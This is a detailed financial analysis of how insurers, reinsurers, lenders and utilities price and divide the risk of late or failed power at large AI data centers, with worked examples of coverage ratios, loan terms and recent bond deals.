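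Investors charge for uncertainty. On parametric bonds for US disasters other than earthquakes, they have received an average of 3.5 times the expected loss. At that multiple, an insurer would pay about $14 million a year for a $200 million bond with an expected loss of 2%, or $4 million, a year. The bond also has to compete with ordinary reinsurance, which was getting cheaper at the January 2026 renewals. Swiss Re executives said in September that using investors' money for data centers had to make economic sense (Artemis' *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective* (2026)).

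Storms suit catastrophe bonds because scientists have decades of records and models that can simulate thousands of possible seasons. Investors can also spread their risk by owning bonds for storms in different regions, which seldom strike at the same time. There are far fewer large grid failures to learn from, and the grid has changed a lot since the 2003 failure, with new data centers still changing it every month. Storm models also don't include operators' decisions or the settings of protective equipment, which help determine whether a fault spreads.

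Choosing a trigger for the payout is also difficult. Wind speed over a campus is a reasonable guide to the damage there, but a substation failure is a poor guide to lost income because many sites would switch to their generators. Investors buy catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. They might find bonds that cover blackouts less attractive, since a blackout that stopped several AI companies could cause a loss on the bond and lower share prices on the same day.

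Investors have accepted some outage risk. In April 2026 Parametrix placed a $35 million bond that protects the reinsurer Hannover Re if Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud service suffers a long outage (Wells (2026), in *Parametrix places $35m cloud outage cat bond for Hannover Re*). It was the third and largest bond of its kind. The $35 million would replace 13 days of income at the $1 billion-a-year site in the earlier example. By comparison, the fund manager Euler ILS hopes to start with about $1 billion of natural catastrophe cover for data centers. Insurance Journal's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk* (2026) reported that several investors had also approached Aon.

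A storm bond can help with some power losses. If a tornado destroys a substation several miles from a data center, the bond could pay for the lost income, provided its terms include damage there. It would not cover an electricity shortage that no storm caused.

### What underwriters ask about power

Underwriters can't wait for a long record of claims, because only a few of the new large sites are fully operating. Swiss Re Institute describes insurers using engineering surveys, test reports and live readings from equipment instead. For power, the useful questions are fairly practical:

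| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Do the two grid feeds come from separate substations? | If they share one, a single transformer fire cuts both |
| How long will stored fuel last? | The site may have to outlast a flood or a frozen pipeline |
| Is there a spare transformer? | A replacement can take one to three years |
| Who runs the on-site power plant? | Most data center developers have never run one |
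| Has the owner tested a complete loss of grid power? | A faulty switch may work until it has to carry the full load |

If the 100-megawatt data center loses its only main transformer and waits two years for another, it loses $365 million of rent. A spare that engineers can install in 30 days would cut that loss to $15 million. An insurer therefore has good reason to lower the premium for an owner who buys a spare, even if it costs $8 million and is never used.

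Insurers are also changing their engineering standards. FM's 2026 guidance for data centers raised the recommended fire resistance of walls from one hour to two and tightened its advice on sprinklers, according to Swiss Re. It did so partly because manufacturers now put lithium-ion backup batteries inside the server racks, where they can start a fire next to the most expensive equipment. In FM's 15-year record of data center losses, fires were 11% of the events but 42% of the cost.

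Insurers limit what they cover where they remain unsure. Swiss Re Institute reports that policies often exclude service credits to tenants, and that owners are accepting larger retentions, the part of each loss they pay themselves. With a large retention, the policy doesn't pay for most power failures. In the Uptime Institute survey described earlier, only about one in five significant outages cost more than $1 million, so an owner with a $50 million retention would pay for nearly all of them. The insurer would cover only the rare, very large losses, which it knows least about.

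### The claim that insurers use old data

In July 2026 SAMP Risk, which sells risk analysis to insurers, argued that insurers were pricing grid risk with outdated surveys. Its argument is about power stations, not data centers. If a power station breaks down, its owner may have to buy replacement power at the market price to supply the electricity it promised to the grid. An insurer that last surveyed the plant two years ago may be assuming a price that is far too low.

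Wholesale electricity in PJM's region averaged $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the increase to data centers. At those prices, replacing a day's output from a failed 500-megawatt plant would have cost about $1.6 million, compared with $930,000 the year before.

Recamara says the price of replacement power has risen roughly tenfold in two years, but that figure describes what PJM pays generators to be available, which rose from $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt-day. The price of the electricity itself rose 76% in a year. That increase is still enough to make an old survey misleading, though SAMP Risk has an obvious interest in saying so.

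The argument applies directly to a data center owner who sells spare power to the grid. For other data centers, the problem is usually a lack of data. A senior source told Insurance Insider that reinsurers wanted "way more data" on how these sites would perform. An underwriter could have perfect records of diesel generators that run twice a month and still not know how often a gas engine will break down when it has to follow the power demand of an AI training run all day.

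### Whether prices are rising or falling

The price of insuring large properties has been falling. Howden reported that risk-adjusted rates for property catastrophe reinsurance fell 14.7% at the January 1, 2026 renewals. Rates fell 17.5% for "direct and facultative" cover, which includes reinsurance for individual large properties and is probably the closest measure for data centers. By September, reinsurance prices had "softened considerably", according to *Howden Re urges reinsurance and retro cedents to preserve capital flexibility* (Evans, 2026).

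Prices fell because reinsurers had made good profits and had more money to put at risk, not because disasters cost less. Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* (2026) raised the company's estimate of average yearly losses by $19 billion. Rob Newbold, who runs Verisk's catastrophe business, warned that a quiet hurricane season can make insurers behave as if the risk had eased.

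A premium can rise even when the rate falls. If the value of a campus doubles as the owner installs chips and the rate falls 17.5%, the premium rises by 65%. Average rates are also a poor guide to the price of covering a site with its own power plant. Brown & Brown found higher prices and tighter terms for such sites. This can happen while average rates fall, because insurers with plenty of money may still not want to risk too much of it in one place. An owner with an ordinary grid connection and separate buildings is in the best position to ask for a lower rate.

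### Gas plants and insurers' emissions commitments

Many large insurers have promised to reduce the emissions linked to their business, but data center operators are now asking them to insure new gas plants. A 100-megawatt gas plant running all year emits roughly 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. O’Hanlon (2026) examined this conflict in *Can insurers square AI data centres with ESG targets?*, published in the trade magazine Insurance Post in November 2026.

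Whether insuring a data center's gas engines breaks an insurer's fossil fuel commitment depends on the commitment's wording. Allianz and Munich Re, for example, stopped insuring new oil and gas fields and new oil-fired power stations in 2023, but their rules don't prohibit insuring gas-fired ones. An insurer with such rules can cover the engines, though critics may say it is ignoring the rules' purpose.

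Targets for total emissions have a similar weakness. A common accounting standard from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials has insurers count a share of a business customer's emissions equal to the premium divided by the customer's revenue. An insurer that collects $1 million from a data center with $182.5 million in yearly rent counts about 0.5% of its emissions, or 2,200 tonnes. At that rate, an insurer could cover a great many gas plants before its target became hard to meet.

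The commitments could have more effect on which insurers join a tower. An insurer with a stricter policy might accept the data hall but refuse the gas plant. The owner would then need other insurers for the plant and might end up with separate policies, which can leave a gap in cover for lost rent.

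## What lenders and investors require

Borrowed money pays for most of a large data center. Lenders earn only the interest they agreed to, so they care more about what could stop its rent payments than about how profitable the site might become. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by a law firm that works on these financings, calls power the main data center risk.

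### Where the money comes from

The owner first pays for land, design and deposits with its own money, called equity. A construction loan then covers most of the building cost, and the lender releases it in stages as engineers certify the work. Once the tenant is paying rent, the owner raises long-term debt, often by selling bonds, and uses it to repay the construction lender. Some developers now sell bonds before they build, which leaves bond investors with the construction risk that banks used to take.

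Investors and companies made about $450 billion of data center deals over five years and financed them with more than $300 billion of debt, according to Manzi, Georges and colleagues, who write for S&P Global. In October 2026, S&P Global Ratings (2026) launched a dashboard of the North American deals it rates. The dashboard covers 32 deals worth $105.3 billion, 58.3% of it project finance, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026).

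In project finance, a company that owns only one site borrows the money, and the lenders usually have no claim on its parent's other assets. The company's only income is what the tenant pays, so if power arrives late, or fails for long enough that the tenant can stop paying, the company has no income to repay the debt.

### How a delay affects repayment

Lenders measure their cushion with the debt service coverage ratio:

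coverage ratio = income after operating costs ÷ interest and principal due

Suppose a site is expected to earn $300 million a year and owes $200 million a year on its debt, so its ratio of earnings to debt payments is 1.5. If it opens six months late and the payments still fall due, it earns $150 million in the first year, which lowers the ratio to 0.75 and leaves the owner $50 million short.

Insurance pays only if damage caused the delay. The table assumes delay in start-up cover with a two-month waiting period, so the insurer pays for four of the six months.

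| First year | Income plus insurance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Site opens on time | $300 million | 1.50 |
| Fire delays opening, policy covers all lost income | $250 million | 1.25 |
| Fire delays opening, policy covers debt payments only | $217 million | 1.08 |
| Utility is late, nothing is damaged | $150 million | 0.75 |

With a ratio of 1.5, the site could open four months late and still make its first year's payments. Many deals have a much smaller cushion. The rating agency KBRA (2026) calculated an average ratio of 1.14 for the $14 billion of notes that finance a campus for Oracle in Michigan. Oracle has to pay rent from a fixed date, whether or not the campus is finished, and it also pays all the operating costs, so the landlord's income should barely vary. If the rent depended on the opening date instead, a delay of about six weeks would use up the first year's cushion.

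Lenders have to expect some delay. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that Sightline Climate found 26% of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 ran late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates.

### Insurance terms in a loan agreement

Lenders increasingly require strong insurance during construction and operation, according to Allianz Commercial (2026). The loan agreement normally lists the policies the owner must keep, and letting one lapse is a default even if the owner has made every payment.

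| Term | What lenders commonly ask for | Why they want it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Full cost of construction, or a lower figure that their own adviser accepts | The building secures the loan |
| Delay in start-up cover | At least the debt payments, for 12 months or more | The site has no other income |
| Right to the proceeds | Large payments go to an account the lender controls | The owner can't spend the money elsewhere |
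| Insurer's credit rating | A− or better | A large claim could bankrupt a weak insurer |
| Notice of cancellation | About 30 days | The lender can pay the premium itself |

The lender usually lets the owner spend a small insurance payout on repairs. After a very large loss, the lender can choose between rebuilding and using the payout to reduce the loan. Lenders also ask for policy wording that protects their claim if the owner breaks a policy condition. Otherwise, an owner who hid a known fault could leave the lender uninsured too.

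The minimum rating makes a high limit harder to reach, because it rules out some insurers that might have taken a share. It also affects owners who insure themselves through a captive, since most captives have no rating. A lender may accept a captive only if rated reinsurers agree to pay the lender directly.

Borrowers try to add an exception for cover they can't buy on reasonable terms. If a lender required insurance against a late grid connection, a borrower without this exception would probably be in default from the first day, because so few insurers offer that cover.

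### Why lenders want limits equal to full value

Swiss Re reports that lenders demand insurance limits equal to the full cost of construction, even though the probable maximum loss is much lower. Jimmy Keime, who heads engineering and nuclear insurance at Swiss Re, told Reuters that a total loss is very unlikely, according to Asia Insurance Post.

Lenders still have reasons to ask for a limit above the probable maximum loss. Suppose a $10 billion campus has an $8 billion loan and a probable maximum loss of $3 billion, and the owner buys insurance with a $3 billion limit. If a disaster destroyed everything, the lenders would recover the $3 billion and the land, and lose nearly $5 billion. They earn no extra interest for taking that risk, and the owner would pay the premium for a higher limit.

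The lenders' average loss depends on how likely a total loss is. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk costs them an average of $500,000 a year, or about 0.006% of the loan, and they could add that to the interest rate with barely noticeable effect. At 1 in 500, it costs them $10 million a year, or 0.125% of the loan, and the extra insurance starts to look sensible. Lenders have no claims history from such sites to help them judge which figure is closer, and the estimate they are given usually comes from engineers working for the owner or an insurer.

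Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly, set tighter insurance requirements than banks, according to a report from the insurer Zurich. Kelly Kinzer, Zurich's global head of construction and surety, said in an interview reported by Life Insurance International that owners used to buy cover up to an agreed loss limit, but lenders now expect them to insure the full value. Kinzer thinks the insurance market has too little capacity for that. The average value of the data centers Zurich insures has grown from $150 million to $3 billion in five years.

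Insurers would like lenders to accept a smaller limit, which would spare insurers from risking billions for a small premium. But a smaller limit is reasonable on campuses with widely spaced buildings and little storm risk, where a single event is unlikely to destroy the whole site. Some lenders evidently compromise already, since Clyde & Co describes developers seeking $10 billion of cover for $30 billion projects, a third of full value.

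The dispute affects whether projects get built. Swiss Re (2026) warned in September that the availability of insurance increasingly affects whether the largest sites can get funding. The dispute has little to do with late power, however, because a higher insurance limit doesn't help when nothing is damaged.

### Protections that don't depend on insurance

Lenders rely on contracts for most of their protection against power problems. Before funding construction, a careful lender asks for a signed agreement with the utility, a connection date and an engineer's opinion on whether the utility can meet that date. If the site will have its own power plant, the lender also asks for the air permit, the equipment orders and the gas supply contract.

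Most of a lender's remaining protection comes from the lease. A take-or-pay lease requires the tenant to pay for its space whether or not it uses the space. The version most useful to a lender also fixes the date rent starts, as Oracle's does. The tenant then bears the cost of a delay, and the landlord may have no lost rent to insure. A tenant that wants cover for delays caused by fire has to buy its own.

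Leases need different wording for power cuts after opening. Clifford Chance recommends treating a cut ordered by the grid operator as an excused event, for which the tenant may get a limited rent reduction but can't end the lease. The firm also describes a way to pay credits without reducing the lenders' payments. Suppose the example site owes its tenant a $2 million credit for one month. The tenant still pays the full $25 million, and the lenders take the $16.7 million they are due. The credit comes out of the remaining $8.3 million, leaving the owner $6.3 million.

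A lease is worth little if the tenant can't pay, and many AI computing companies are young and have no credit rating. A large technology company may therefore guarantee the rent. At Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana, the tenant is Fluidstack, a cloud company working on behalf of Anthropic. Google's guarantee covers $7 billion of rent and about $2 billion of other costs such as energy and insurance, according to New Project Media's *JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs to back Hut 8’s Louisiana data center*.

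A guarantee's start date matters as much as its size. Clifford Chance advises developers to get the guarantee when they sign the lease. If it starts only when rent does, it doesn't protect lenders while they wait for power.

A company's guarantees also weaken as it signs more of them. The rating agency Moody's warned that technology companies risk a "material" deterioration in their credit when they lease data centers to keep the debt off their balance sheets. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reported that S&P takes a milder view.

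Several smaller protections deal with particular problems:

- The lender usually asks to be named on the contractor's surety bond so that it can claim directly. Marsh recommends considering credit insurance as well, which pays when a customer or supplier fails to pay what it owes.
- A reserve account holds several months of debt payments. In the example, a $100 million reserve would cover the $50 million shortfall after a six-month delay, and the site could open up to eight months late before it ran out.
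- Step-in rights let the lender take over the site's contracts if the owner fails. The most valuable may be the grid agreement, since a new owner who had to rejoin the queue could wait years.

Utility deposits, by contrast, protect the utility. The lender has to make sure that the project can afford them and won't forfeit them over a short construction delay.

### When the power plant has its own lenders

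A company that builds a power plant for someone else's data center usually borrows the money. Each project depends on the other, which lawyers call project-on-project risk. Linklaters, a law firm that advises on such projects, considers this risk greatest until both are running.

Suppose the plant should receive $90 million a year from the data center and owes its own lenders $60 million, which is also a ratio of 1.5. If the data center opens six months late and pays only for the power it uses, the plant's first-year ratio falls to 0.75. The plant's lenders will therefore want a take-or-pay contract. But that contract shifts the loss to the data center's lenders, because the late data center then owes $45 million for power it can't use, and its own first-year ratio falls from 0.75 to about 0.53.

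If the plant is late instead, the data center's lenders want compensation from the plant's owner. The plant's lenders want a low cap on that compensation, because a large payment could bankrupt a company whose only asset isn't earning anything yet.

A default by the power plant or the data center raises further problems. Lenders who take over the plant have to keep supplying the data center, or its tenant may be able to leave. Lenders who take over the data center need the plant to keep accepting payment from them. If both projects use one substation, one project's lenders may hold a claim on it while the other's have only a right of access, which might not survive a bankruptcy. The two groups of lenders normally settle these questions in an agreement signed before either lends.

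An owner of both projects can avoid much of this by financing them together, and Linklaters reports that some US owners now do. The lenders then also take on the risk of the power equipment. For fuel cells, that risk depends partly on the manufacturer's finances and who owns the technology, according to Informed Infrastructure's *AI's Power Crunch Puts Fuel Cell Technology in the Fast Lane*. If the manufacturer failed, the owner might not be able to get replacement cells or the right to have another company make them.

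### Ratings and prices in recent deals

Rating agencies treat delay as a credit risk. The table describes three deals, using details from KBRA, The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*, Chowdhry (2026) in *Hut 8*, and Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘*. Ratings of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower-rated bonds are called junk.

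| Deal | Rating | Interest | Protection against delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle campus, Michigan, $14 billion | BBB | 7.5% | Rent starts on a fixed date, and Oracle can't leave because of lateness |
| River Bend, Louisiana, $3.25 billion | BBB− | 6.192% | Google guarantee, capped construction price, no early exit for the tenant |
| Barber Lake, Texas, $1.4 billion | BB− | 7.125% | Cipher, the developer, promises to fund completion |

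Fitch gave Barber Lake its junk rating in 2025 because of "elevated completion risk", mainly from a very tight schedule. At River Bend, banks had agreed to lend up to 85% of construction costs, but Hut 8 later sold bonds that covered 95%, the highest share ever for a bond of this kind, according to Milbank (2026), another law firm. Strong contracts therefore let the owner put in less of its own money, but this leaves less equity to protect lenders from a loss.

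Two other bond issues had the same guarantor but weaker terms. Deep News' *Credit Ratings for AI Data Center Bonds Show Stark Divergence* describes three Fluidstack projects that Google's parent, Alphabet, supported. Only River Bend got an investment-grade rating. At one of the others, both Fluidstack and Alphabet can leave the lease if construction runs more than six months late. If a utility connected power late enough to cause that delay, bondholders could lose both the tenant and the guarantor.

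Investors seem to give these terms less weight than the agencies do. Oracle's Michigan bonds have a higher rating than River Bend's but pay 1.3 percentage points more, or about $183 million a year on $14 billion. Buyers were probably more worried about Oracle's heavy spending, or wanted extra interest for absorbing such a large issue. Goldman Sachs analysts found that investors tend to treat project bonds as one group. The analysts expect prices to diverge as the importance of the contract terms becomes clearer.

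The type of lease may affect a data center's borrowing costs. Beacon Point and River Bend, two projects from the same developer, sold bonds about six weeks apart, and the interest rate for Beacon Point, which is in Texas, was roughly 0.2 percentage points lower. The law firm Clifford Chance attributes this partly to a large technology company renting Beacon Point directly instead of guaranteeing a smaller tenant's lease. But the timing and construction terms also differed, and the firm earns fees for drafting such leases.

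Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle is renting for its work with OpenAI, is the best example so far of what happens when on-site power is late. The developer switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, which still need gas. State regulators twice refused the 17-mile pipeline that would supply the gas, and the pipeline's completion date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. Oracle was considering trucking in gas at about four times the price, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026).

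TMTPost's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* reported that on September 18, banks were quoting the project's $18 billion of loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Lenders would lose $1.6 billion to $2 billion if they sold all the loans at those prices. Within a week, Oracle had declared force majeure, a contract term for events outside a party's control (Salas, 2026, *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*). It was trying to postpone rent and loan payments that might otherwise begin before the site was ready, according to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026).

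The pipeline can't fully explain the fall in the loans' price, because local opposition was also holding up permits and investors were already uneasy about Oracle's debts. Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported that construction continued in October even as another permit proceeding ran late. But the case exposes a weak point in leases with a fixed rent date. If force majeure excuses the tenant from paying, lenders bear the cost of a delay they thought the tenant had agreed to cover. The protection lenders get from deals like Michigan's therefore depends on the force majeure clause.

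S&P Global Ratings warned more broadly on October 23 that grid limits and zoning changes could put more downward pressure on credit quality. It had tracked 146 US projects that were delayed or canceled, about three quarters of them because of local opposition. It also acknowledged that bans had affected few ratings so far, according to 董's article *警告“下调评级”数据中心，标普要给AI债务危机“火上浇油”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

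Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a much smaller figure, three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts. It counts only delays from formal bans, while S&P's count includes other opposition and canceled plans. Many of S&P's 146 projects probably never got as far as borrowing money, so the number overstates the threat to lenders.

A lender can't avoid the risk just by financing many sites. S&P Global's *More Power, Less Cushion* (2026) argues that defaults are becoming more correlated because operators depend on the same grids, equipment and demand for AI. Weaker borrowers already pay more to borrow because of such worries. Developers and AI cloud companies sold $37 billion of junk bonds for US data centers in the first ten months of 2026, over four times the total for all of 2025, and some yields passed 10%, according to MATR's *Nearly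 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026). EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reports that S&P expects weaker borrowers to face higher costs again in 2027.

### Power that data centers never use

Utilities and their investors face the opposite risk. A utility may borrow to build a power plant, a power line and a substation for a data center that never opens or uses only half the power it requested. *An Investor Guide to Addressing Electric Power Risk from Data Center Growth*, by the nonprofit Ceres, lists this as cost recovery risk, alongside the risk that a customer fails to pay.

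In a survey of 612 energy executives, 67% believed that about a fifth of data center requests never turn into real demand, and 60% named unused assets as a risk (Capgemini Research Institute, *AI meets the grid*, 2026). A fifth looks far too low for Texas, where SemiAnalysis expects about three quarters of the requested capacity to disappear. The survey covered 21 countries, most of which have probably had fewer speculative requests than Texas.

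Fitch considers building new plants the riskiest strategy for public power agencies' credit, because the agencies have to borrow heavily and demand may not appear. Bond Case Briefs (2026) reported that these agencies have so far limited the risk by making large customers contribute to the cost. Lipton (2026), in *Unraveling the data center paradigm sharpens public power investment*, argues that bond investors should look at how well each utility's contracts protect them. The 1983 bond default in Washington State shows what can happen without such protection.

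Under a 19-year contract with the Michigan utility DTE, Oracle's subsidiary must pay for at least 80% of the power capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. Oracle also funds battery storage for the site. The state's attorney general has appealed the approval of these contracts and questions whether the collateral would be enough if the data center closed or went bankrupt. ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* reported that outsiders can't check this because the public versions of the contracts omit the terms.

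A long contract can end well before the equipment wears out. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment and plans to recover it evenly over 40 years, or $25 million a year before interest. A customer that must pay 80% of that annual amount for 19 years guarantees only $380 million. The utility needs a large exit payment or another customer to recover the remaining $620 million.

If it finds neither, regulators decide whether households and other businesses pay through their bills or shareholders take the loss. Fitch warned in June 2026 that the risk that utilities would fail to recover costs from customers was growing faster than it had expected, with electricity bills a major issue in that year's elections for governor (Utility Dive). A public power agency has no shareholders, so its customers pay or, in the worst case, its bondholders lose money.

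The utility's investors and the data center's lenders have opposing interests in the size of the data center's minimum payment to the utility. A high minimum protects the utility's bonds, but the data center has to pay it out of its income even in a year when the building is half empty.

### Who bears the remaining loss

Suppose the example site cost $2 billion, funded with $200 million of equity and a $1.8 billion loan. The utility connects it a year late. Because nothing was damaged, insurance pays nothing, and the terms of the lease determine who bears the loss first.

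| Lease terms | Who bears the year's delay |
|---|---|
| Rent starts on a fixed date | The tenant, which pays for a building it can't use |
| The same, but the tenant fails | The guarantor, if its guarantee has begun |
| Rent starts when power arrives | The owner, then the lenders |
| The tenant may leave after six months | The owner and lenders, who may also lose years of future rent |

In the third case, the site owes $200 million and earns nothing. The reserve account pays half. The owner has to find another $100 million, half its original investment, and may decide to give up the site instead. The lenders would then own a finished building with no electricity. If they sold it for $1.5 billion, they would lose about $300 million and the owner would lose everything it put in.

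Some of those lenders may be insurance companies, since life insurers buy long-term private bonds to fund pensions and annuities. An insurance group could exclude the late connection from its property policy and still lose money on the loan.
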